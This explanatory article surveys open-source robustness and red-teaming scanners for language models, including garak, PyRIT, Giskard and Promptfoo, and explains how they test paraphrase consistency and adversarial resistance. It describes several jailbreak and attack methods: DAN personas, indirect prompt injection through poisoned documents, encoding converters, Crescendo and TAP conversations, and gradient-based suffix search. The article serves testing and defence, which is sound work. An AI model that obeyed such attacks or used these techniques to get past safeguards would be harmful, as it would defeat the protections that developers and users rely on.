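# Open-source tools for auditing the robustness of language models, and how developers adopt them

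## What the tools are and what they mean by robustness

Open-source auditing tools for language models are free programs that send a model many altered or hostile inputs, check the responses for failures and report the results. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, generates text in reply to a text input called a "prompt". Developers run the tools before they release a chatbot or after they change the model behind it, and security teams and outside reviewers run them too. Two of the best known are garak, from the chip maker NVIDIA, and PyRIT, from Microsoft. Because anyone may read, run and modify open-source code, a customer or a regulator can in principle repeat a developer's test with the same program.

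Testing a language model by hand is slow and hard to repeat. In their paper on NVIDIA's tool garak, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) observed that testers picked up most of their methods from Twitter and Discord, and that published attack code often needed heavy modification before it would run against a different model. Models also change while in use, sometimes from one day to the next. A program that keeps many attacks in one place and runs them against any model removes much of this work. It is harder to say what the results measure, because "robustness", the usual word for it, refers to two different things.

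### Two senses of robustness

Robustness is how well a target (the model or application under test) keeps behaving acceptably when its input is reworded, corrupted, or written by an attacker.

In the first sense, robustness means that a model's answer stays the same under small changes to the prompt that should not affect the correct answer. Testers call these changes perturbations. For example, if one bank customer asks how to unblock a card and another asks the same thing with a typo and a different word order, both should get the same answer. Fiddler AI's *Introducing Fiddler Auditor* presented a tool that tests for this by paraphrasing a prompt and comparing the outputs.

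The second sense is resistance to an attacker who chooses words to make the target misbehave. The attacker may try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to drop its restrictions, or a prompt injection, which inserts instructions that override the developer's. Garak mostly tests this kind of resistance.

The two kinds of test can use the same operation. garak has components called buffs that put a prompt into lowercase, paraphrase it, or translate it into another language and back, and Fiddler Auditor also paraphrases prompts. The tests start from different text and have different criteria for passing. A model should keep its answer when a tester paraphrases a harmless question, and should still refuse when a tester paraphrases a harmful request. The same failure rate also means different risks. If one rewording in fifty produces a bad answer, a bank can take that as a rough estimate of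 how often its customers will get one, but an attacker who can retry at will needs only one rewording that works.

Both senses differ from accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase is stable, and if the tester supplies no reference answer, Fiddler Auditor measures only how similar the outputs are. A more capable model can also be less resistant to attack. The instructions in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compare two OpenAI models on attacks that hide an instruction in a text encoding. The older model, a small relative of GPT-3, was vulnerable to only two of the encodings, while ChatGPT was much more susceptible. This is probably because a model must be able to decode a hidden instruction before it can follow it.

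Safety covers more than robustness. A model that writes malware when a user plainly asks for it has a safety problem, even though nobody has perturbed the input or tricked the model. garak tests for this too, with a family of probes made up of prompts that a responsible model should not answer. Another family checks whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist, whose names a criminal could then register. A "fail" in a garak report is therefore not always a failure of robustness. A model can also withstand every attack and still be useless, because it refuses everything. A test made up only of attacks cannot detect over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they look harmful.

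All of this presupposes some idea of what the target should do. Derczynski and colleagues, drawing on work by Wallace and others, argue that an attack can take place only where the application builder's intentions are explicitly known. The same frank paragraph about drug doses might be correct in a tool for pharmacists and a failure in a homework helper. A general-purpose scanner has assumptions about what the target should do built into it, and these may differ from the developer's.

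### A model or an application

A language model on its own takes a prompt and returns text. An application adds other parts: a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), retrieval (a search step that adds documents to the prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, and tools that let the model take actions such as sending an email.

Those parts can make an application more or less robust than the bare model. A filter may stop a jailbreak that works on the bare model, but retrieval gives an attacker a way in that the bare model does not have. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) separates model-level weaknesses, such as jailbreaks, from system-level ones, such as an instruction that an attacker plants in an email for an AI assistant to process. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker editing a Wikipedia page that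 the application later fetches and passes to the model. Such attacks are called indirect prompt injection.

Most scanners can connect to either kind of target. Garak can connect to anything that takes text and returns text, including a chatbot with no language model in it. But connecting to an application doesn't mean testing all of it. In October 2026, the developer of raginject, a small tool for testing injections delivered through documents, compared the larger tools, with an obvious interest in finding a gap. According to that comparison, garak sends the text of a poisoned document inside a single prompt and has no built-in way to plant it in the application's own document store. A garak run can therefore show that the model obeys an instruction in a document it is given, but not whether the application would have retrieved that document. Promptfoo, another widely used tool, can generate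 poisoned documents, but the tester has to load them.

*Garak Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, adds that flaws in authorisation (who may see or do what) need separate tests. PyRIT has drawn more attention for testing applications. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* assessed how well it handles attacks on agents, applications that plan and act with some independence. The threats included false entries in an agent's memory and misuse of its tools, two components that a bare model lacks.

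A scan of a model is weak evidence about a product that runs on it, and a scan of that product is of little use to other customers of the same model.

### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

An evaluation measures how well a system does on a defined set of tasks. The Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, is a typical evaluation tool, with more than 60 academic benchmarks in subjects such as reasoning and mathematics. Red teaming, a term that came to AI from warfare via cybersecurity, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A red team succeeds if it finds one serious weakness, even if it can't express its results as a percentage.

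Derczynski and colleagues want security testing to work more like red teaming. They argue that a benchmark for attacks goes out of date faster than other benchmarks, because attackers work to get around known defences while developers work to score well against known attacks. This is a good argument, but a scanner also runs a known collection of attacks and reports failure rates, which makes it look a lot like a benchmark.

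"Audit" is the loosest of these words. In its fuller sense, it means examining a particular system against stated criteria and leaving evidence that others can check. *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, is an example. It covers a whole application, an open-source support chatbot that answers questions from retrieved documents. A scanner can supply part of the evidence for such work. According to garak's *FAQ*, the log of each run contains the model's settings, every prompt, every response and their scores, so an auditor can see exactly what the tester did. But a person still has to choose the criteria and examine everything the probes don't cover, so calling these programs auditing tools is a little generous.

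In first-party testing, the organisation that built or deployed a system tests it. According to AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, Microsoft drew on its experience of red teaming its own Bing Chat and Copilot when it built PyRIT. In third-party testing, an outside organisation tests the system. Giskard, a company that makes an open-source tool and also sells a commercial platform, has called such independent evaluation crucial. Many cases combine the two, as when a bank tests its own chatbot, which runs on another company's model. All these testers may run the same program with the same command, but their access and incentives differ. The bank, for example, can read its chatbot's system prompt and filter logs, but it also has a launch date to meet.

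### The design that scanners share

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined four scanners in the second half of 2024 and found the same architecture in each. Each scanner has a set of probes, modules that each send one family of test inputs to a target. Each probe is paired with a detector, which classifies the target's response as acceptable or as a failure, and the failures go into a report. The names vary (garak calls the target a "generator", PyRIT calls its detectors "scorers", and Giskard's current version has "checks"), but the parts correspond fairly well.

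One of NVIDIA's examples for garak shows how an input moves through them. It tests GPT-2, a small, old model, against a jailbreak called DAN, short for "do anything now".

1. The tester types one command that names the target and the probe. A component called the harness loads the probe and looks up the detectors that the probe recommends.
2. The probe sends its prompt, which tells the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. A buff may alter the prompt on the way. garak collects ten responses to each prompt by default, because the output varies from one try to the next.
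3. The detector searches each response for strings such as "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken" and gives it a score. Under the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or more is a "hit", meaning that the attack worked. (A refusal that happened to repeat one of the strings would match as well.)
4. garak counts. If three of the ten responses are hits, the line for this probe and detector reads FAIL, with a failure rate of 30%.
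5. The whole exchange goes into a log with one record per line, the hits go into a second file, and a web page summarises the run, listing first the probes that drew the highest rate of failures from the target.

A full scan repeats this for every probe that garak has, and some probes send thousands of prompts.

In the DAN run, a person wrote both the prompt and the list of strings in advance. Brokman and colleagues call such components static, as opposed to components that use a second language model. PyRIT can run an attack as a conversation. An attacking model writes a message, the target replies, and a judge model (a language model that serves as the detector) determines whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. The loop ends when the attack succeeds or reaches a set limit. The version of Giskard they tested started from a description of the application. One model turned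 the description into requirements, another wrote prompts meant to make the application violate them, and the judge received the requirements along with the response. Their example application was an assistant for organising workshops, for which no stock list of attacks exists.

Static tests need few resources and are easy to repeat exactly, but Derczynski and colleagues concede that a fixed plan makes an audit brittle and covers only a limited part of what users might type. garak therefore also has a few adaptive probes, which generate new attacks based on the target's output.

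### From CheckList to the current tools

Both senses of robustness had tools before chatbots became popular. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method for testing the behaviour of language-processing models beyond their accuracy, and John Morris and colleagues published TextAttack, a framework for adversarial attacks on them. Early attacks replaced characters or swapped words for synonyms. Fiddler AI cites both projects as foundations for Fiddler Auditor, which *Fiddler Auditor* (Patterson, 2023) reported on June 19, 2023. The tool's novelty was using one language model to write paraphrases for testing another. It does not seem to have lasted. As of March 2025, the latest change to its code dated from March 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

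The tools that lasted mostly test robustness in the second sense. garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval all date from 2023, and Microsoft opened the PyRIT repository that December. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a more general evaluation framework for which testers supply their own tests. Giskard's team started work in 2021, and in 2024 Derczynski and colleagues described its software as not focused on security. That description is now out of date, because the rewrite that Giskard (2026) announced in April 2026 includes a scanner for jailbreaks and prompt injection in agents. Giskard's library uses the Apache 2.0 licence (Cankurt, *Giskard*) and PyRIT uses the MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use.

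The August 2025 edition of Evelyn Yee's inventory of such software lists 24 entries. Several only reformat prompts or collect known jailbreaks, so the list of main tools for testing a language model is shorter.

| Tool | Maintainer | Licence | Target | Tests | Detector | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Models; any web endpoint that returns text | Mostly fixed, a few adaptive | Keywords and trained classifiers | NVIDIA; Derczynski and colleagues |
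| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | Models and applications | Fixed datasets and generated conversations | Mainly judge models | AppSec Santa; Brokman and colleagues |
| Giskard | Giskard | Apache 2.0 | Models, agents and pipelines | Mostly generated for the application | Written checks and judge models | Cankurt; Brokman and colleagues |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | Open source | Models, above all those that write code | Fixed | Pattern rules and code analysis | Brokman and colleagues |
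| Promptfoo | Promptfoo | Open source | Models and applications with retrieval or tools | Generated for the application, plus ready-made sets | Includes judge models | Kaplan and colleagues; Yee |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Open source | Models, and systems with retrieval or tools | Supplied by the tester | Chosen by the tester; may be a judge model | Yee |

The evidence that these projects are still active is stronger for some than for others. Rubinlake records a garak release in September 2026, and AppSec Santa records a PyRIT release in February. A comparison by raginject from October 2026 lists Promptfoo as a current tool. The descriptions of CyberSecEval and Inspect above date from 2024 and 2025, so details may have changed. New scanners with the same design also keep appearing. pkg.go.dev's *Augustus* (2026) lists a July 2026 version of one such scanner, written in the programming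 language Go, with more than 210 attacks.

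## Testing whether rewording changes the answer

Developers can test whether rewording a question changes a model's answer even when nobody has written down the right answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, describes three types of test and applies them to programs that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Its results for Google's classifier illustrate all three.

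- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. "I didn't love the food" should come out as negative. The classifier failed on 76.4% of sentences built on this pattern.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter. When the testers swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, the classifier's verdict changed in 20.8% of cases.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output a known way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive, but after additions of this kind the positive score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

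Only the first type of test needs labelled examples, so a company can run the other two on its own unlabelled customer messages. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

A classifier's outputs are easy to compare because each is one of a few labels, but a chatbot can phrase the same answer in many ways. An invariance test for chatbots therefore needs a way to determine whether two passages mean the same thing, and most of the difficulties come from this step.

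### Fiddler Auditor step by step

Few developers seem to have taken up Fiddler Auditor. Ecosyste.ms recorded 178 GitHub stars for it in March 2025. But its method is simple and typical of such tools. Fiddler AI launched it with an example that used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. The company's demonstration video covers what appears to be the same example in more detail.

1. The tester enters a prompt and, if possible, a reference answer. The prompt asked which popular drink science had proven to extend life by many decades. There is no such drink, and the reference answer said so.
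2. A second language model paraphrases the prompt, in this case five times.
3. The target answers the original prompt and every paraphrase. The tester had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.
4. The tool scores the answers for similarity. If there is a reference answer, it compares each answer with that, and Fiddler AI calls this a test of correctness. Otherwise it compares the answers with one another, which is a test of robustness.
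5. A report lists every version of the prompt with its answer and highlights the failures. Any answer with a similarity below 0.7 failed.

For the similarity score, the tool passes each answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts on similar matters get similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

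similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. If n answers have similarities s₁ to sₙ and the threshold is t, a tester can summarise them in two ways:

mean similarity = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

pass rate = (number of answers with a similarity of at least t) / n

The mean score and the pass rate can give different impressions. Four answers at 0.95 and one at 0.20 have a mean of 0.80, which looks fine although one customer in five got a bad answer. The pass rate reveals the bad answer but depends heavily on the threshold. In the documentation for LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, an example response about the colour of the sky scores 0.722. It fails at the default threshold of 0.8 but would pass at the 0.7 used in Fiddler's demonstration.

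### What five rewordings can establish

In the launch example, the model answered the original prompt wrongly, with "red wine", and gave the desired answer to one of the five paraphrases. Fiddler AI presented this as a model that hallucinates (makes things up) when someone paraphrases a question. But paraphrasing didn't cause the original error, and if anything one paraphrase corrected it, so the example is better evidence that the model was wrong about drinks than that it was sensitive to wording.

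One pass in five paraphrases also gives a very imprecise estimate of the pass rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%. If half of all paraphrases passed, a tester who tried five would still see one pass or none about 19% of the time. Five passes in five are no more reliable, because a model that fails on one rewording in eight will pass all five about half the time.

These figures are valid only if the five paraphrases are a random sample of the ways people might ask the question, and they are not. One model wrote them all from one question, probably in much the same style. Using a hundred paraphrases would narrow the interval without fixing this. It is usually better to use the extra trials to test more questions, and to take some rewordings from real users.

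AuditLLM, an open-source tool by Amirizaniani, Martin and colleagues (2024), uses a more careful method to reword questions. *AuditLLM* calls each rewording a "probe", a narrower use of the word than garak's. A small model, Mistral 7B, writes five probes for each question. They are meant to be relevant, meaning that each keeps the question's intent and would have a similar correct answer, and diverse, meaning that they sound like different people. In live mode, the user picks the probes that seem most likely to expose inconsistencies, and the tool highlights sentences in the answers that are at least 60% similar. Batch mode does the same for a spreadsheet of questions, except that the user doesn't pick the probes.

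Picking probes by hand is a good way to find a weakness, but the failure rate among those probes can't be used to estimate what customers will see. For the batch mode, Amirizaniani and colleagues plotted the probes' similarity to the original question against the answers' similarity to the reference answer, and they expect a well-balanced model to produce a line at 45 degrees. This is a strange target, because a model that answered every probe correctly would produce a flat line near the top of the chart, however different the probes were.

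### Four false readings and their controls

**The paraphrase changes the meaning.** The model may then rightly give a different answer, but the report will show a failure. The usual control is to screen the paraphrases before testing the target model on them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose between protecting a living being and an object, used one model to rewrite 285 prompts. Two other models independently checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints of the task, read naturally, and changed the wording. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either model objected on any point, leaving 262 prompts to analyse. They found no reliable shift in the behaviour of the four models they tested, but note that other rewordings might still have an effect. Strict screening could also remove the awkward phrasings that cause trouble in practice,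 so it helps to have a person read some of the rejected rewrites.

**The similarity score misses a negation.** "You can get a student loan from us" and "You can't get a student loan from us" share almost every word but have opposite meanings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that embedding similarity mainly reflects a text's topic and leaves out negation. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a check meant to detect when an AI agent's instructions had changed their meaning. One of his alterations turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. The check caught none of 56 such alterations.

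A stricter threshold would not have separated the altered instructions from the faithful rewrites, because the altered instructions scored between 0.83 and nearly 1 and the faithful rewrites between 0.87 and 0.99. Frias also tried LlamaIndex's answer grader at its default threshold with nine embedding set-ups, and it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers. His test sets are small and he wrote them within a single project, so the exact rates may not carry over to other applications. The direction of the error probably does, because *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found the same thing after negating a reference answer and measuring how close it remained to the original.

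A tester can check for this in advance by collecting pairs of answers from the application. Some pairs should say the same thing in different words, and others should say opposite things in nearly the same words. If both kinds of pairs get similar scores, the score is of no use for that application. Someone else should write a second set of pairs, because a model trained to spot contradictions looked like a promising replacement for the score on Frias's first set but did little better than chance on a set written in a separate session. A judge model can compare the answers instead, but it also makes errors.

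Answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Amal Iyer, who created Fiddler Auditor, ran into this in Fiddler AI's *AI Forward* workshop. He asked a chatbot for an imaginary bank about the penalty for letting a savings account fall below its minimum balance. The chatbot had no information about any penalty, so it made one up, $10 a month. Two of the five paraphrases produced the same figure, and GPT-4, which served as the judge, passed those two because they matched the first answer. It failed the other three, which differed.

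Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found the same thing on a larger scale in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, which compared consistency with accuracy in 34 models. The two were positively correlated among the larger models (0.79) but negatively correlated among the smaller ones (−0.51). Six of the 34 models averaged 24% on questions with four options. A model that chose the same option every time would score about the same, and rewording the questions would never change its answers.

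A model's answers can be consistent but wrong, so auditors can compare them with a reference answer wherever one exists and report correctness and consistency separately. Directional tests also help because they penalise a model that ignores its input. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested open and commercial models on questions and their negated versions. The models often gave the same answer to both, which an invariance test would have counted in their favour.

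**Random variation can look like sensitivity to wording.** Suppose a chatbot answers acceptably only 80% of the time, whatever the wording, because its output varies randomly. A tester who sends an original prompt and five paraphrases once each will see at least one failure about three times in four, and may well blame the wording. AuditLLM is open to this mistake because it runs the target model at a temperature of 0.5, and Amirizaniani and colleagues acknowledge that a repeated question gets different answers. A temperature of zero reduces the problem, but Iyer warned his audience to expect some variation even then.

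The control is to send the unaltered prompt many times as well and see how much the answers differ. Only variation beyond that can count as sensitivity to wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to experiments that change one detail of a prompt to see whether it matters. It compares the effect with that of a harmless paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text, and in one analysis also with repeated sampling of the original. Repetition matters most when the samples are small. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores models on how unusual a creature they can invent for another planet, Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of the prompt. Each of the five new wordings had only ten responses, so some of that spread may be chance.

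### How sensitive models are to wording

Researchers disagree about how large the effect is, partly because they measure different things. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the content of the question. One scoring method used the probability the model assigned to each answer option and ignored what it would write. Under that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a judge model scored the written answers instead.

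This is convincing for average scores, but individual answers are less stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of answers, and for 27% of the questions the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this rose to 48%. Lunardi and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, with five paraphrases for each of about 53,000, and found that a typical model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of them. They always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain this. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small open models lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy under paraphrase, although some paraphrases turned wrong answers into right ones. A benchmark score can hide these changes because gains and losses partly cancel in an average, but a customer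 who gets a wrong answer isn't helped by an improvement in someone else's.

The broadest recent measurements come from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper that applied four kinds of alteration to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. A judge model reviewed samples of every kind, and three experts labelled samples of the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the crucial information. For each kind, the table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging alteration, averaged over the six benchmarks.

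| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing hardly affects most of these models, but typos do, so a tool that only paraphrases will miss the more damaging kind of variation. The paraphrases may also have been too easy. GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's tidy, standard prose might be simpler to answer than the original question. GPT-5 is the exception, dropping almost six points on paraphrased questions, but it ran with its reasoning turned down, so the figure may not apply to normal use. However, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only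 slightly, reducing its average drop on the worst word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have newer successors.

Romanou and colleagues also report a brittleness score, which is easy to misread. They mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of these marks into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across wordings

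The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. It is roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A score of half is possible even when wording affects far fewer than half of the questions. For example, a model that always gets 80 questions out of 100 right, and gets the other 20 right under half of the wordings, has an accuracy of 90% and a total variance of 0.09, of which 0.05 comes from wording. Its brittleness score is 56%, although wording affects only 20 of the questions. Because the researchers ran each test only once, the score also includes any random variation, and they describe it as an upper bound.

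Rewording can also change how models rank. In *Brittlebench*, a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, while Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing left the ranking of their 34 models almost unchanged. These results are compatible because the average accuracy of the 34 models ranged from 24% to 87%, so most were too far apart to swap places. But when a developer is choosing between two models with similar scores, a few typos or a pair of quotation marks could reverse their order.

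## Generating hostile tests

Typos and paraphrases resemble what ordinary users write, but testing a target against an attacker requires prompts designed to make the target misbehave. A tool can store prompts that people have written, alter them automatically, have a language model write new ones, have that model converse with the target, or search for an attack using the target's internal numbers. Unlike stored prompts, conversations and searches adapt to the particular target, but they take more computation per test.

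### Stored prompts and automatic alterations

garak relies mostly on stored prompts. According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, whoever adds a probe should state its goal, cite a source for the technique (ideally an academic paper, but a social media post will do), and decide whether it belongs in the default scan. The tester then only has to name a target. Most stored-prompt tests need no second model to write attacks, so nearly all the cost lies in collecting the target's responses. There can be a lot of them. The 2024 version of garak that Brokman and colleagues tested had 3,947 prompts, which at ten responses each comes to almost 40,000 responses. NVIDIA includes only part of one set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, because the full set would take too long to run.

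Some stored prompts come from methods that originally adapted to their targets. garak's "adaptive attacks" module is named after research in which the attacker adjusted a template and searched for a suffix to go with it. garak's probe only combines a template with stored requests, so a tester who sees the name in a report could easily assume, wrongly, that the probe adapted to the model being tested.

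PyRIT can alter prompts with components called converters. A converter might reverse the characters, translate the text, or encode it in Base64, which rewrites data as a string of ordinary letters, digits and symbols. Microsoft also lists converters for audio, images and video. The tester supplies the seed prompts or loads a dataset of them. Microsoft (2025) sorts the techniques into easy, moderate and difficult for testers who don't want to choose among them, and experts can chain several together. The number of tests grows quickly. Ten seed prompts and 20 converters give 200 tests, and using the converters in ordered pairs gives another 3,800. Simple conversions take very little computation, but each test still needs a response from the target. Some tests will be wasted if the target can't decode the altered text.

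A garak probe normally pairs one technique with one kind of harmful request. If a role-play that asks for software product keys succeeds, the tester can't tell whether the model would have provided them without the role-play. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature, still experimental and incomplete in July 2026, that separates the technique from the behaviour it is meant to produce. The tester picks a technique and a list of behaviours, and the probe applies the technique to each. The design also calls for a plain request first, because if the model complies with that, its compliance under attack isn't evidence that the attack works.

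A pipeline built on garak uses the same idea to save money. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes the pipeline as a preview feature, which the company advises against using in production.

1. A model writes test prompts from a description of each category of harm, varying the region, demographic group and writing style.
2. The pipeline sends every prompt to the target unaltered.
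3. It retries the refused prompts with hostile system prompts.
4. It translates those that the target still refuses, by default into Mandarin Chinese.
5. An attacking model rewrites whatever remains, using the target's previous replies.

The expensive attacking model therefore runs on the fewest prompts. Those prompts also produce the refusals that are hardest to overcome, so the model's success rate can't be compared with those of the earlier steps.

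### Models that write attacks

garak's simplest attack writer is a version of GPT-2 that runs on an ordinary processor. Its developers trained it on conversations in which a language model had ended up producing toxic text. It sends the target up to five messages per conversation, trying to steer it the same way. garak discloses that the developers chose the training data with the same detector that scores the target's responses. This keeps the attacks and the scoring consistent, but it also creates a blind spot. If the detector misses politely worded contempt, for example, the attack writer has had no such examples to learn from, and the scan won't flag any that turn up.

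Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. A model rewarded by a safety classifier for writing attacks may learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can detect much more. The NVIDIA team wanted a model that could pursue any attack goal stated in plain language, including goals it had not seen in training. They started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

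1. For each goal, such as getting a target to write malware, a much larger model lists specific examples and ways to disguise the request. It also writes a marking scheme for judging success.
2. The pipeline combines the examples and disguises into instructions for the attack writer, 36,220 of them for training.
3. The attack writer produces an attack, the target replies, and a judge model applies the marking scheme.
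4. The attack writer gets a low reward if its output contains no readable attack, a slightly higher one if the attack fails, and a high one if it succeeds. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

For the new goals, the researchers measured success with garak's detectors, which the model had not encountered in training. This was sensible because a model can learn to exploit quirks in the judge that rewards it. The trained versions succeeded more often than the original Qwen3-8B on both old and new goals. The comparison was fair because the original had the same detailed instructions, but it doesn't show that the trained model is better than a skilled person.

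### Conversations with the target

In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, an attacking model converses with the target. According to Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Orchestrator*, the tester has to supply an objective, an attacking model with a strategy in its system prompt, a target, and a description of what counts as success.

PyRIT also has ready-made strategies. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes two of them. Crescendo starts with harmless requests and gradually escalates, exploiting the target's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier responses. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries several versions of a prompt, drops the unpromising ones and creates variations of the rest.

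garak's multi-turn attack is called GOAT. Before each message, the attacking model writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about its progress towards the goal, and a strategy. The target sees only the message itself. By default, garak picks five goals at random and allows five turns for each. With one conversation per goal, that is at most 25 messages to the target, plus about as many calls each to the attacking model and the judge.

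GOAT's developers advise testers to use different models as attacker, target and judge, because sharing a model between these roles can hide failures. The default attacker has only 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so if its attacks fail, the target may be robust or the attacker may be weak.

### Search with access to the weights

If the tester has the target's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, a program can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. Let x be a harmful request and y the opening of an answer that complies with it. The program looks for a suffix s, to go after the request, that minimises

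L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

where p is the probability that the target assigns to y. It uses the weights to shortlist small changes to the suffix, keeps the change that lowers L most, and repeats. The result often looks like gibberish. The cost is mainly computing time on graphics cards.

Testers of commercial models usually don't have the weights, so they run the search on an open model and try the result on the real target. Dheekonda and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which suffixes transferred between model families. According to its *Release Notes* (2026) for October 22, Dreadnode added such searches to its red-teaming software, which require the user to supply an open model as a stand-in. If the suffix fails on the real target, the tester learns little, because the two models may be too different.

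garak includes a suffix attack called BEAST, but garak's default scan leaves it out, along with GOAT. A developer who reports a clean default scan has therefore tested mostly stored prompts.

### Tests for a particular application

Giskard bases its prompts on requirements drawn from the application's description, because a ready-made prompt library wouldn't cover details such as a bank's rules on discussing mortgages. For some kinds of attack, the version that Brokman and colleagues tested used predefined requirements instead.

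The method can also produce false failures. In one of their examples, the description said that the assistant worked without any external mechanisms, but the model that wrote the requirements still included a requirement for a mechanism that let users report problems. When the assistant refused to help someone hack a school's computers, the judge failed it for lacking that mechanism. A person could read the requirements before the scan and delete such mistakes in a few minutes.

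In September 2025, Giskard (2025) announced attacks for its commercial Hub that also draw on the application's tools and the documents it consults. Giskard's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a Hub feature, added in February, that questions the agent and drafts the description for the user to edit. This saves work, but the draft records what the agent does, which may differ from what it should do. If a bank's chatbot has been giving investment advice without permission, the draft may list investment advice among its abilities, and tests based on that draft won't treat such advice as a violation.

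Red Hat's pipeline lets the tester define categories of harm in a table, and its sample table shows how easily that can go wrong. One category, for an imaginary bank, covers customers who want to report suspicious transactions. The pipeline counts a prompt as safe only if the model refuses it, so a chatbot that helped a customer report fraud would fail. Few banks would want their chatbot to turn these customers away, though the test might suit a bank that wants its staff to handle all such reports.

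Developers configure Promptfoo with a file in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, the file defines the tests and the model or application to be tested, plugins generate the attacks, and the software grades the responses automatically. Some plugins cover a single industry, such as the telecoms plugins in Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026) for January. Developers can keep the file with their code and review every change to it. But when a model writes the attacks, the same file may produce different prompts each time it is run, so anyone who wants to repeat a test exactly has to save the prompts too.

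### Testing the code that models write

Meta's CyberSecEval builds one of two kinds of test from each example in a database of insecure code. An autocomplete test gives the target model the ten lines before the insecure code and has it continue. An instruct test describes in ordinary language what the code should do and has the target write it. The target fails if its code repeats the insecure practice. Both tests represent a programmer who wants code and may not notice a flaw in it, rather than a hostile user.

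Meta's security experts wrote the rules for recognising insecure code, and the Insecure Code Detector applies them with pattern matching and code analysis tools. The same detector finds the examples for the tests and marks the target's answers, so if the rules don't cover a flaw, the tests won't include examples of it and the marking won't catch it. According to Brokman and colleagues, experts could extend the tests with thousands of publicly catalogued weaknesses, but this takes knowledge of both security and AI.

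### How much the tools covered in 2024

Brokman and colleagues ran four tools against Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. To compare the tools, they sorted about 35 types of attack into five categories. The table shows how many prompts each tool had in each category.

| Tool | Jailbreak | Gradient-based | Context and continuation | Code generation | Multi-turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
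| garak | 802 | 41 | 2,852 | 252 | – | 3,947 |
| PyRIT | 310 | – | – | – | 20 | 330 |
| Giskard | 90 | – | 100 | – | – | 190 |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | – | – | 757 | – | 1,008 |

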